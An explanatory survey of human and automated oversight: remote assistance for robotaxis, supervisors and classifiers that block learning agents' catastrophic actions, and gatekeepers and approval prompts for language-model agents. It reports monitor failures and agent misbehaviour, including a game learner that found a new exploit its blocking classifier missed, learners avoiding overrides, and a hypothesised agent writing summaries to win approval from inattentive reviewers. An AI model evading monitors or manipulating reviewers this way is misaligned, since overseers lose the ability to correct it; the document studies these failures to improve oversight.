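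This design removes the deadline for a human response. The backup policy runs on the vehicle, so a slow answer should cause a delay rather than a crash. The design also allows a few people to support many vehicles. Waymo (2026) told Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about its remote staff, that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. It also said that agents answer within seconds and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. A ratio of one agent to 43 cars works only if few cars need help at once. If a tenth of the fleet asked at the same moment, 300 cars would be waiting for 70 people.

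A remote agent's advice can still lead a vehicle into danger. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and asked a remote agent whether the bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

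The companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice, but a car that requests help because it is uncertain may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. In this case, the car was right to stop, and consulting a person made the outcome worse. The NTSB places the agent in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence, and Waymo's agents in the Philippines may also lack one.

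### Remote staff who drive

Tesla also lets its remote operators drive. In its letter to Markey, the company describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position. An operator can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph.

Tesla's Robotaxis have crashed five times while remote operators were controlling them, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026). The details come from reports that Tesla must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the first three crashes.

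| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

The regulator's reports support this account. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, reproduces the narratives from the first 17 reports. Two of them describe a remote operator driving into the fence and the barricade, in both cases with a safety monitor in the car. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, examined a later release with 43 Tesla reports and also counted five such crashes. For two of the five, Tesla had not listed a remote operator in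 the field meant for recording one, so a search of that field alone would miss them.

These operators were not short of time, since in at least four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not continue before they took over. They more likely struggled to understand the scene, because they saw it only through cameras and could not feel the car move. Signal delay adds to the problem, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in that time, which is a long way in a tight space like the gap between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is. The speed limit seems to have kept the damage small, and the three most recent crashes injured nobody.

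Waymo has built a more limited tool for a similar purpose. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

### Why crash reports cannot show how often takeovers succeed

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but the reports cover only crashes. If an operator frees a stuck car without hitting anything, nobody has to report it.

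The probability that a takeover ends in a crash is

crashes during takeovers / all takeovers.

The reports show how many takeovers ended in a crash, but not how many takeovers there were. Five crashes would be a failure rate of 10 per cent if Tesla's operators have taken control 50 times, but 0.01 per cent if they have done so 50,000 times. Tesla does not disclose the total, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, and the regulator warns that it has not adjusted the crash counts for either.

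Even the top number may be incomplete, because companies must report a crash only if it causes certain kinds of harm and the automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before it. If a remote operator had been driving for a minute before the crash, a company might conclude that it didn't have to report it.

The reports suggest that remote driving has more reported crashes per mile than the rest of the fleet's driving. Remote operators were driving in 5 of the 43 crashes, or about 12 per cent, so the rates would be equal only if remote driving made up about 12 per cent of the miles. Tesla says remote driving is rare and slow, so its share is probably far smaller. If it were 1 per cent, remote driving would have about 13 times as many reported crashes per mile as the rest of the fleet's driving.

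That still would not show that the operators drive worse than the software, because they get the car only when it is in trouble, often in a tight space. A fair test would compare similar stuck cars, some moved by remote drivers, some by the software with advice and some by staff sent to the scene. It would also count the harm caused by cars left waiting in the road.

The same file cannot show that giving advice is safer than remote driving. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, but neither company lets its staff drive the cars remotely in normal service. If bad advice led to a crash, the report would list the software as the driver. The school-bus incident would not have to appear in the file, because there was no crash.

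## When should a robot in training call for a person, and what does it learn from being overridden?

Remote staff assist vehicles that can already drive. A robot still learning makes far more mistakes, so it needs a supervisor more often, and every takeover can change what it learns.

### Why trial and error needs supervision

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a reward for each and gradually favours those that earn the highest rewards. Many such programs are model-free, meaning they do not predict what an action will do. They learn that an action is bad only by trying it, or something similar, and getting a low reward. A car that learned this way would have to hit pedestrians to learn to avoid them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. For high-stakes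 uses, it recommends a designated supervisor whom the system can ask for help.

Robots can make their early mistakes harmlessly in simulation. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, describe how a robot could practise in increasingly realistic virtual environments until it can work in the real world, and then keep learning there. It still needs safeguards at that point, because simulators leave things out. People are especially hard to simulate, as Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error*, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

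### A person who teaches a program to block

Saunders and colleagues tested human supervision on three Atari video games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame. They slowed the game to give the person time to react, which would be impossible with real traffic. Whenever the learner chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person blocked it, substituted a safe action and replaced the usual reward with a penalty.

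The researchers then paused the game and trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to predict which actions the person would block. They set its threshold to avoid missing any catastrophe, even though this meant blocking some safe actions. The classifier then replaced the person as gatekeeper, and the learner trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. They chose outcomes that a player can avoid at the last moment, which meant the supervisor did not need to be good at the game.

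| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Learners without supervision caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not seem to slow learning down, and the supervised learners also scored well.

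In Road Runner, the learner could score more by dying at the right time, because it then repeated the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The first version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to catch it. The classifier didn't intervene, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level without supervision. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained classifier, which is the version in the table, cut the death rate to a twentieth.

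A high score on the supervisor's own examples is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work as a gatekeeper, because the situations change as the learner improves. The Pong classifier held up better, blocking every catastrophe by several other learners, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But it only had to recognize a very simple danger, being too close to the bottom of the screen.

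A penalty alone made catastrophes much rarer but never stopped them. For comparison, the researchers trained learners that received the penalty but were free to carry out the catastrophic action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything a learner could gain in a game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. In Pong, catastrophes continued because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. Once the learner avoids the forbidden zone, all its new experience comes from elsewhere, and it gradually forgets to avoid the zone. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

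### How much watching that takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*.

Here *t* is the time a person needs per observation, *N* is the number of catastrophic actions the classifier needs as examples, and *ρ* is the number of observations the person sees for each of them. For Pong, this gives

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours.

The figure is so low because a beginner constantly attempts catastrophes. Once the learner avoided them, *ρ* rose to about 100,000. If the learner had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of uninterrupted watching, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. So a more careful learner makes the gatekeeper harder to train. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers expect a person would have to watch for at least a year.

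Handing over to the classifier still saves a lot of work. The short version of *Trial without Error*, published in 2018, reports that labelling 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and estimates that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. But 5 million frames are 125 batches of 40,000, which would take 500 hours at 4 hours per batch.

Saunders and colleagues suggest, among other ways to reduce the burden, letting the person take a break while the learner is far from danger. This requires a method for deciding when to call the person back, and they point out that it must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

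### Asking for help on a budget

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) built a robot that decides for itself when to call a person. The robot first learns to imitate a person's demonstrations of the task. It then attempts the task, calls the person when it needs help, and trains further on whatever the person does during the takeover.

The robot calls a person if either of two numbers is too high. The first is *novelty*, which the researchers measure by how much several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the demonstrations, disagree about what to do. The second is *risk*,

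*Risk*(*s*, *a*) = 1 − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *Q* is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will complete the task after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later success counting for less. Risk covers situations that are familiar but difficult, such as lowering a ring over a peg that it barely fits.

The robot has to pass a stricter test to get control back. Its proposed action must be close to what the person is doing, and its risk must be below a second, lower threshold. This is hysteresis again, used to replace many brief interruptions with fewer, longer ones.

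The user sets only a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may call for a person. With a budget of 1 per cent, the robot sets each of its two thresholds for calling, one for novelty and one for risk, at the level that only 1 per cent of its past states exceeded. It regains control only when its risk of failing is below the median for those states. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a call at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent.

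A budget for help requests is easy to understand, but unlike a threshold based on costs, it picks out the worst 1 per cent of situations however bad they are. A beginner robot that is in trouble a fifth of the time will therefore ask too rarely, while an expert robot will keep asking about situations it could handle.

### Did the robot ask at the right moments?

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. A person gave 30 demonstrations and then helped during 10,000 steps of practice. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with plain imitation, a method in which the person watches constantly and decides when to step in, and two earlier methods in which the robot asks for help. The last two columns show averages per successful attempt during training.

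| Method | Success alone | Success with help available | Takeovers | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24 of 100 | – | – | – |
| Person decides (HG-DAgger) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| Robot asks (SafeDAgger) | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| Robot asks (LazyDAgger) | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| Robot asks (ThriftyDAgger) | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

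The novelty and risk tests both seem to matter, because the robot's success rate without human help fell to 49 of 100 attempts when the researchers removed either one. But ThriftyDAgger also received more than twice as many human actions per attempt as any of the other three methods, and these extra demonstrations probably explain part of its lead.

ThriftyDAgger interrupts the person less often than LazyDAgger, but its takeovers last longer. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person by multiplying the number of takeovers by the length of each one plus the time lost in switching. If each switch takes *L* steps, the burden per attempt is 0.88*L* + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.46*L* + 13.2 for LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore burdens the person less only if each switch takes more than about 52 steps.

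Switching can easily be that burdensome for people who have other work to do. In a second experiment, ten volunteers each looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the volunteers found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the next best method, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the volunteers found 21 pairs. When the volunteers gave up the card game and watched the robots constantly, the robots completed only 5.1 tasks, probably because three robots are hard to watch at once.

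The researchers also had a surgical robot route a cable around four pegs, using only camera images. After training, it succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 of 15 when the person had decided when to step in during training, and 0 of 15 after imitation alone. The difference between 12 and 10 could easily be chance. With help available, both methods succeeded every time.

These results measure task completion. A ring that misses its peg does no harm, and the robot can try again. Twenty successes in twenty attempts are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, which would be far too high if a failure meant an injury.

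### Learning when to ask

Copies of a policy, like the predictors in a world model, can agree and still be wrong. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from simulated driving. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the expert thought it necessary to step in, but the learner's uncertainty stayed low. Later, the learner's uncertainty on a certain curve would still have triggered a call, even though it could already handle that curve.

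Their learner instead predicts whether the expert would intervene. It trains a score towards −1 for the expert's actions and towards +1 for its own actions when they clearly differ from the expert's. A further term passes high scores back to the steps that lead up to a disagreement, so the learner can ask for help before it makes the mistake. The scores fall as the learner comes to act like the expert.

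After 2,000 steps of expert help, this learner reached its destination on 82 per cent of unfamiliar roads, compared with 58 per cent for ThriftyDAgger with the same help and 84 per cent for the expert. Without the term that looks ahead, the learner's rate fell to 57 per cent. It used the expert on 24 per cent of steps, against 21 per cent for ThriftyDAgger, so its advantage came from getting help at better moments. The expert in these tests was a neural network, which, unlike a person, never tires, looks away or makes a clumsy correction.

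Xue, An and Yan designed the method in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* for imperfect helpers. A separate program, the gating agent, decides when to call a person. After each call, the person says whether it was justified and whether this takeover went better than the previous one. The gating agent learns from these answers because the researchers reason that people judge takeovers more reliably than they perform them. The driving policy never copies the person. It receives only a penalty of 1 for the step just before each call.

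Students with little or no experience of the driving simulator then supervised learners while the researchers added random delays to the controls. Afterwards, the learner with a gating agent completed only 40 per cent of its test drives alone, but the best method that required constant supervision managed 19 per cent. The gated learner had also needed supervision for 7,900 of 20,000 steps instead of all of them. Its safety cost, which counts collisions and departures from the road, was higher, at 5.8 per test drive compared with 3.9, perhaps partly because it drove further.

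Calling a person is useful only if the person can help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used records of past help to train a policy that decides when a robot exploring unknown terrain should ask for directions. The robot asks when it is making little progress and a person's directions are likely to help. Twenty people supervised a real four-legged robot while also checking the objects it had detected.

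| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored in 10 minutes | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The robot learned only when to ask for help, and its way of navigating stayed the same. The approach also needs care where safety is at stake, because a policy trained on people's record will stop calling them for dangers they have usually handled badly. Unless a backup takes over, the robot will then face those dangers without help.

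The helper can also be another AI model. *PICA* (2026) describes a robot arm whose fast control policy calls Astra, a larger general-purpose model. To avoid reacting to a momentary alarm, the robot combines several recent decisions before calling and waits for a while after each intervention. If it uses up its allotted steps, it must call Astra.

### What an override teaches the learner

When a supervisor replaces a robot's action, the learning algorithm can use either the action the robot proposed or the one it carried out. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the effect on learning depends on which one the algorithm uses.

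Take a delivery robot that can either cross a busy road or go round by a bridge. Crossing is quicker and earns a reward of 3, while going round earns 2. The reward does not count the danger. A supervisor stops the robot in nine out of ten attempts to cross, which earns it nothing, and overlooks the tenth. (The numbers are invented.)

Suppose first that the robot credits each reward to the action the machine *executed*. Crossing earns 3 whenever it happens, and the stops count as a separate action. If the robot credits the reward to the action it *proposed*, the stops count against crossing, which is then worth

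0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3.

| Robot learns from | Value of crossing | Value of going round | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | 3 | 2 | Crossing |
| Proposed action | 0.3 | 2 | Going round |

The first robot ignores the supervisor. It keeps trying to cross for as long as it runs, earns an average of 0.3 per trip and has to be stopped nine times out of ten. The second adapts and soon hardly needs the supervisor.

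Once the supervisor is removed, the first robot crosses the road on every trip. The second goes round at first, but if it is still learning and occasionally tries other routes, it will discover that crossing now earns 3 and start crossing too. Neither robot has learned that the road is dangerous, because its reward doesn't reflect the danger.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, behaves like the first robot when it learns from executed actions. It eventually settles on the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Designers can make it account for overrides by recording the proposed action instead, provided that the supervisor's response depends only on the state and that action. Evolution strategies adapt to overrides without recording either action, because they try out whole policies and keep those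 with the highest total reward. Learners that adapt may also find unintended ways to avoid overrides.

The proof for Q-learning covers only learners that keep a separate value for every state and action, so it does not cover large neural networks. It also requires the robot to execute every action repeatedly. A supervisor who stopped every attempt to cross would violate that condition. The robot would never learn what crossing earns, and its choice would depend on the value it started with.

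A learner that ignores overrides cannot come to rely on being corrected, which could help if the supervisor will leave after training. But such a learner also ignores other things that interfere with its actions. In one test, it could pick up a small reward by moving over a bottle of whisky, after which many of its moves were random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it valued its later moves as if it could still carry them out. Evolution strategies avoided the bottle. A robot that ignores damage to its own motors in the same way will not learn to prevent it.

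A robot learns something lasting from an override only if designers turn the override into a training signal. ThriftyDAgger trains the robot to copy what the person did, while Saunders and colleagues penalize the blocked action. If the delivery robot had been penalized for every blocked attempt, it could have learned to go round without ever crossing, although it might still have forgotten this later, as the Pong player did.

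### Taking the supervisor away

In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) also used blocking and penalties to train a real vehicle from scratch, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a program as its supervisor. Before training, they divided the track into small cells and the car's heading into 41 directions. They then repeatedly deleted every state from which all steering angles led off the track or into a deleted state. The remaining states formed the safe set.

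Ten times a second, the supervisor simulates the car's next state. If that state is outside the safe set, the supervisor steers towards the middle of the track instead and gives the learner a penalty of 1. This penalty is the learner's only reward, so it learns nothing except how to avoid being overridden. (Not every state in the safe set need be recoverable by steering towards the middle, but this caused no crash in training.)

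The real car started with random steering and trained for two laps, about 800 decisions, without a crash. The supervisor overrode most of its choices at first and hardly any towards the end. Training took about ten minutes, including stops for computation. The car then drove a lap without the supervisor in 32.5 seconds, compared with 35.5 seconds for a learner trained in a simulator and transferred to the car. It also completed laps of a second track it had never seen.

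In simulation, three learners trained under the supervisor and three trained by crashing and starting again were tested for 20 laps per track. On a scaled copy of the Monaco circuit, the supervised learners completed 95 per cent of their laps without a collision, compared with 70 per cent for the others. The two groups also had different rewards, so the supervisor's blocking may not explain the whole difference.

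Unlike results from supervised driving, a test like this shows whether the learner still depends on its supervisor. The Monaco drivers had become largely independent, but one lap in twenty still ended in the kind of collision the supervisor was meant to prevent. The ring-threading robot depended more on its helper, succeeding 73 per cent of the time alone and 100 per cent with help.

The number of overrides at the end of training is a poor substitute for a test without the supervisor. A car that still needs one correction in every 1,000 decisions to stay in the safe set looks almost perfect under supervision, but alone it would crash about every 100 seconds. The supervisor has also kept the car away from the states it would need to recover from on its own. A test that always starts the car in the middle of the track will not show how it copes after a skid leaves it pointing at the wall.

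The Pong player that had mastered its game still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games while it kept learning. When the researchers switched learning off and made it always choose its preferred action, they recorded no attempts. Before removing the supervisor, designers should therefore stop the learning and count how often the supervisor still intervenes. For the model car, 50 minutes without an intervention would be 30,000 decisions. Even if those decisions were independent, that record would rule out only rates above one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, and a rate of one in 10,000 would mean a crash about every 17 minutes.

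## Do forecasts before each action make software agents safer?

In simulated tests, gatekeepers that forecast the consequences of each action have made software agents break fewer safety rules, and in some tests the agents also completed more tasks. The forecasts seem to explain only part of that improvement. Many agents instead ask a person to approve risky actions, but in an experiment with more than a thousand people, participants caught only about one dangerous command in seven.

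### Harm without equations of motion

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose actions such as clicking a button, writing a file or running a command. The model reads the result of each action before choosing the next. A monitor can calculate a car's stopping distance from its speed and brakes, but no formula gives the consequences of deleting a file. They depend on which programs need the file, whether a copy exists and whether somebody wanted to keep it. To forecast them, the monitor needs general knowledge of computers and the people who use them.

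Harm may also appear many steps after an action. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets a project to run by changing which version of the Python programming language the whole computer uses. Other programs that relied on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the operating system. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak confidential data.

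Unlike cars, software agents can usually wait safely, so a gatekeeper can refuse an action, make the agent replan or ask a person. But stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 legal analysis, warns that kill switches and rollbacks may fail against irreversible actions. A leaked password cannot be made secret again, for example, so the gatekeeper has to check actions before the agent takes them.

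### SafePred: asking a language model what will happen

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the organisation's safety documents and extracts what they require and forbid. It then merges duplicates and stores each rule separately with its scope and risk level. Chen's team also adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.

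A language model serves as the world model. Each time the agent proposes an action, the model receives a text description of the screen, along with the action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It then predicts what will change on the screen, how the action will affect the rest of the task, and which rules the action would break. A fixed function turns the list of broken rules into a risk score. If the score is within the threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the world model explains the problem and suggests a safer approach, and the agent revises its plan and tries again.

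In one test, an agent was about to type a placeholder password into an administrator prompt. The world model predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts, and the agent left the prompt for a person to fill in.

SafePred's world model describes an action's long-term effect in a few sentences rather than simulating each step. Chen and colleagues considered step-by-step simulation unreliable because a web page can change or an attacker can insert text at any point. A short description avoids errors that compound across simulated steps, but it gives no definite horizon or probability, so it is hard to check against what happens later.

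The researchers tested SafePred with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm and 84 web tasks from WASP. In the WASP tasks, attackers had planted instructions in the web pages, a technique called *prompt injection*. The researchers compared SafePred with a general safety prompt, with giving the agent the rules directly, and with HarmonyGuard, a gatekeeper that judges actions without forecasting.

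| Protection | OS-Harm: followed rules | OS-Harm: finished task | WASP: followed rules | WASP: finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules in prompt | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The agent carried out its actions in these tests, so the results show fewer violations, not just better classification. However, a language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules and, on OS-Harm, whether it had finished the task.

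SafePred was only slightly better than its rivals at labelling individual actions. On recorded WASP runs, it labelled 90.6 per cent of actions correctly and wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe ones, compared with 89.5 and 5.2 per cent for HarmonyGuard. SafePred's advice probably explains much of the improvement in completed tasks. For example, the rule about serving the task lets SafePred interrupt an agent that keeps repeating a useless click. But HarmonyGuard also gave corrective advice and ran on the same language model, so advice from a second model does not explain all of SafePred's lead.

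The evidence about delayed harm is much more limited. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without protection and in all 44 with SafePred. With the general safety prompt, it also followed the rules in all 44 but finished only one task. When the researchers removed SafePred's long-term forecast, compliance fell to about the unprotected level.

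Chen and colleagues report that SafePred finished 35 per cent of these long-term tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage, which is also the figure for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the completed short-term tasks from the total leaves 11 completed long-term tasks out of 44, compared with 10 without protection. SafePred therefore prevented three violations and gained one completed task on the tasks its long-term forecast was meant for. The researchers acknowledge that current benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

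SafePred roughly tripled the average delay, though HarmonyGuard was just as slow. A smaller version of SafePred, trained on 1,575 examples of larger models' predictions, followed the rules in 94 per cent of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23 per cent of the tasks. Its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

### DreamGuard: learning where a run is heading

In DreamGuard, an unmodified language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small network then updates a fixed-size memory of the run and predicts the state that would follow the action, so a large model doesn't have to reason about every action.

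Lin and colleagues trained this network in two stages. It first learned from recorded runs to predict a numerical summary of the next observation. They then used labels marking hazardous steps to teach it an immediate-hazard score and a score for risk that is building up. If the first hazardous step is number *h*, the target for the build-up score at an earlier step *t* is

exp(−(*h* − *t* − 1)/1.5),

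for up to three steps before the hazard. Counting backwards from the hazard, the targets are 1, 0.51 and 0.26, and earlier steps get zero.

When the agent runs, DreamGuard averages the build-up score in two ways, one over a short recent window and one with older steps gradually fading. It combines these averages with the immediate-hazard score. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three numbers after weighting, the combined risk is

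1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

Values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 combine to about 0.66, so several weak warnings can add up to a strong one. This could help with the clusters of errors that Yan and colleagues found in agents' records. DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate-hazard score is too high, and holds it for a cautious response if the combined risk is too high.

The researchers set the threshold for a hold by recording the highest combined risk in each of a set of safe runs, then choosing a level that only a fraction *α* of those runs would exceed. With 99 safe runs and *α* = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th lowest value. This controls false alarms per run, which matters because a long run has many chances to trigger one. If a monitor wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe actions, as SafePred did, and its errors were independent, about 60 per cent of safe 20-step runs would contain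 a false alarm.

The threshold keeps false alarms near *α* only if new runs resemble those used to set it. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark about risks that build up over several steps, then used the same thresholds elsewhere.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
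| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

False alarms were about three to eight times as common on the unfamiliar benchmarks. Even the 3.7 per cent rate is uncertain. The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. If so, 3.7 per cent represents one false alarm in 27 safe runs, and the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent.

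These figures measure classification, not harm prevented. The runs were recordings, so a flag could not change what happened next. A flag also counted as a success even if it came after the harmful step.

Lin and colleagues also ran 100 live cases in which an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used simulated tools for up to six steps. In 48 of them, something could lead the agent into an unsafe action, and the other 52 were harmless. They compared gatekeepers including TS-Guard, a model trained to check the safety of each step.

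| Gatekeeper | Unsafe cases kept safe, out of 48 | Harmless tasks completed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

This test provides evidence of fewer harmful outcomes, but only with simulated tools. DreamGuard kept the agent safe in 26 more cases, while the agent completed two fewer harmless tasks. TS-Guard came within three cases of DreamGuard's safety result. Lin and colleagues set *α* to 0.6, which by design would hold about 60 per cent of the safe calibration runs, so the loss of completed tasks could be larger in other work. SafePred reduced the number of tasks the agent completed in this test, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it increased the number. Their test used a different agent and different tasks, and the developers of a rival system ran this one.

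The most direct evidence about forecasting comes from a version of DreamGuard that scored the current state instead of the predicted next one. On ASSE-Security, this version flagged 76.1 per cent of unsafe runs, compared with 77.2 per cent for the full system, but its false-alarm rate was 25.4 per cent instead of 9.8 per cent. Forecasting therefore prevented many false alarms but barely improved DreamGuard's detection of unsafe runs.

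DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per decision, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. But DreamGuard does not suggest a safer action, so the agent or a person has to find one. Neither system has a guarantee like the Bayesian harm bound.

When danger is rare, most alarms will still be false, so a company that sends every flagged action to a person for approval will mostly be sending safe ones.

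### The person who clicks "approve"

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements for human approval. The agent can pause before every consequential action, act first and show the results for review, or work alone until a warning sign, such as an irreversible command, triggers a request for approval. Pausing before every consequential action looks safest but produces the most requests.

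In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Their attention declines over many routine approvals and their skills fade without practice, much as Bainbridge described for earlier automation.

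They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count each approval as a success and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers approve, so its reward would depend partly on their inattention.

The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe is a hypothesis. They present no new measurements, and some of their evidence about fading skills comes from essay writing and other work unlike supervising an agent. One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan.

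The evidence for approval fatigue is better. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. A high rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

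Anthropic therefore paid for a test with planted dangerous commands. A research firm recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automatic classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

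| | Dangerous commands caught, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Person | 143 (13.6%) |
| Classifier | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either | 943 (89.6%) |

Only six people stopped a command that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would therefore have stopped hardly any more commands than the classifier alone.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own database is at risk. Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product.

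It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their projects could explain part of the gap. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so it does not show the rate of harm in ordinary use.

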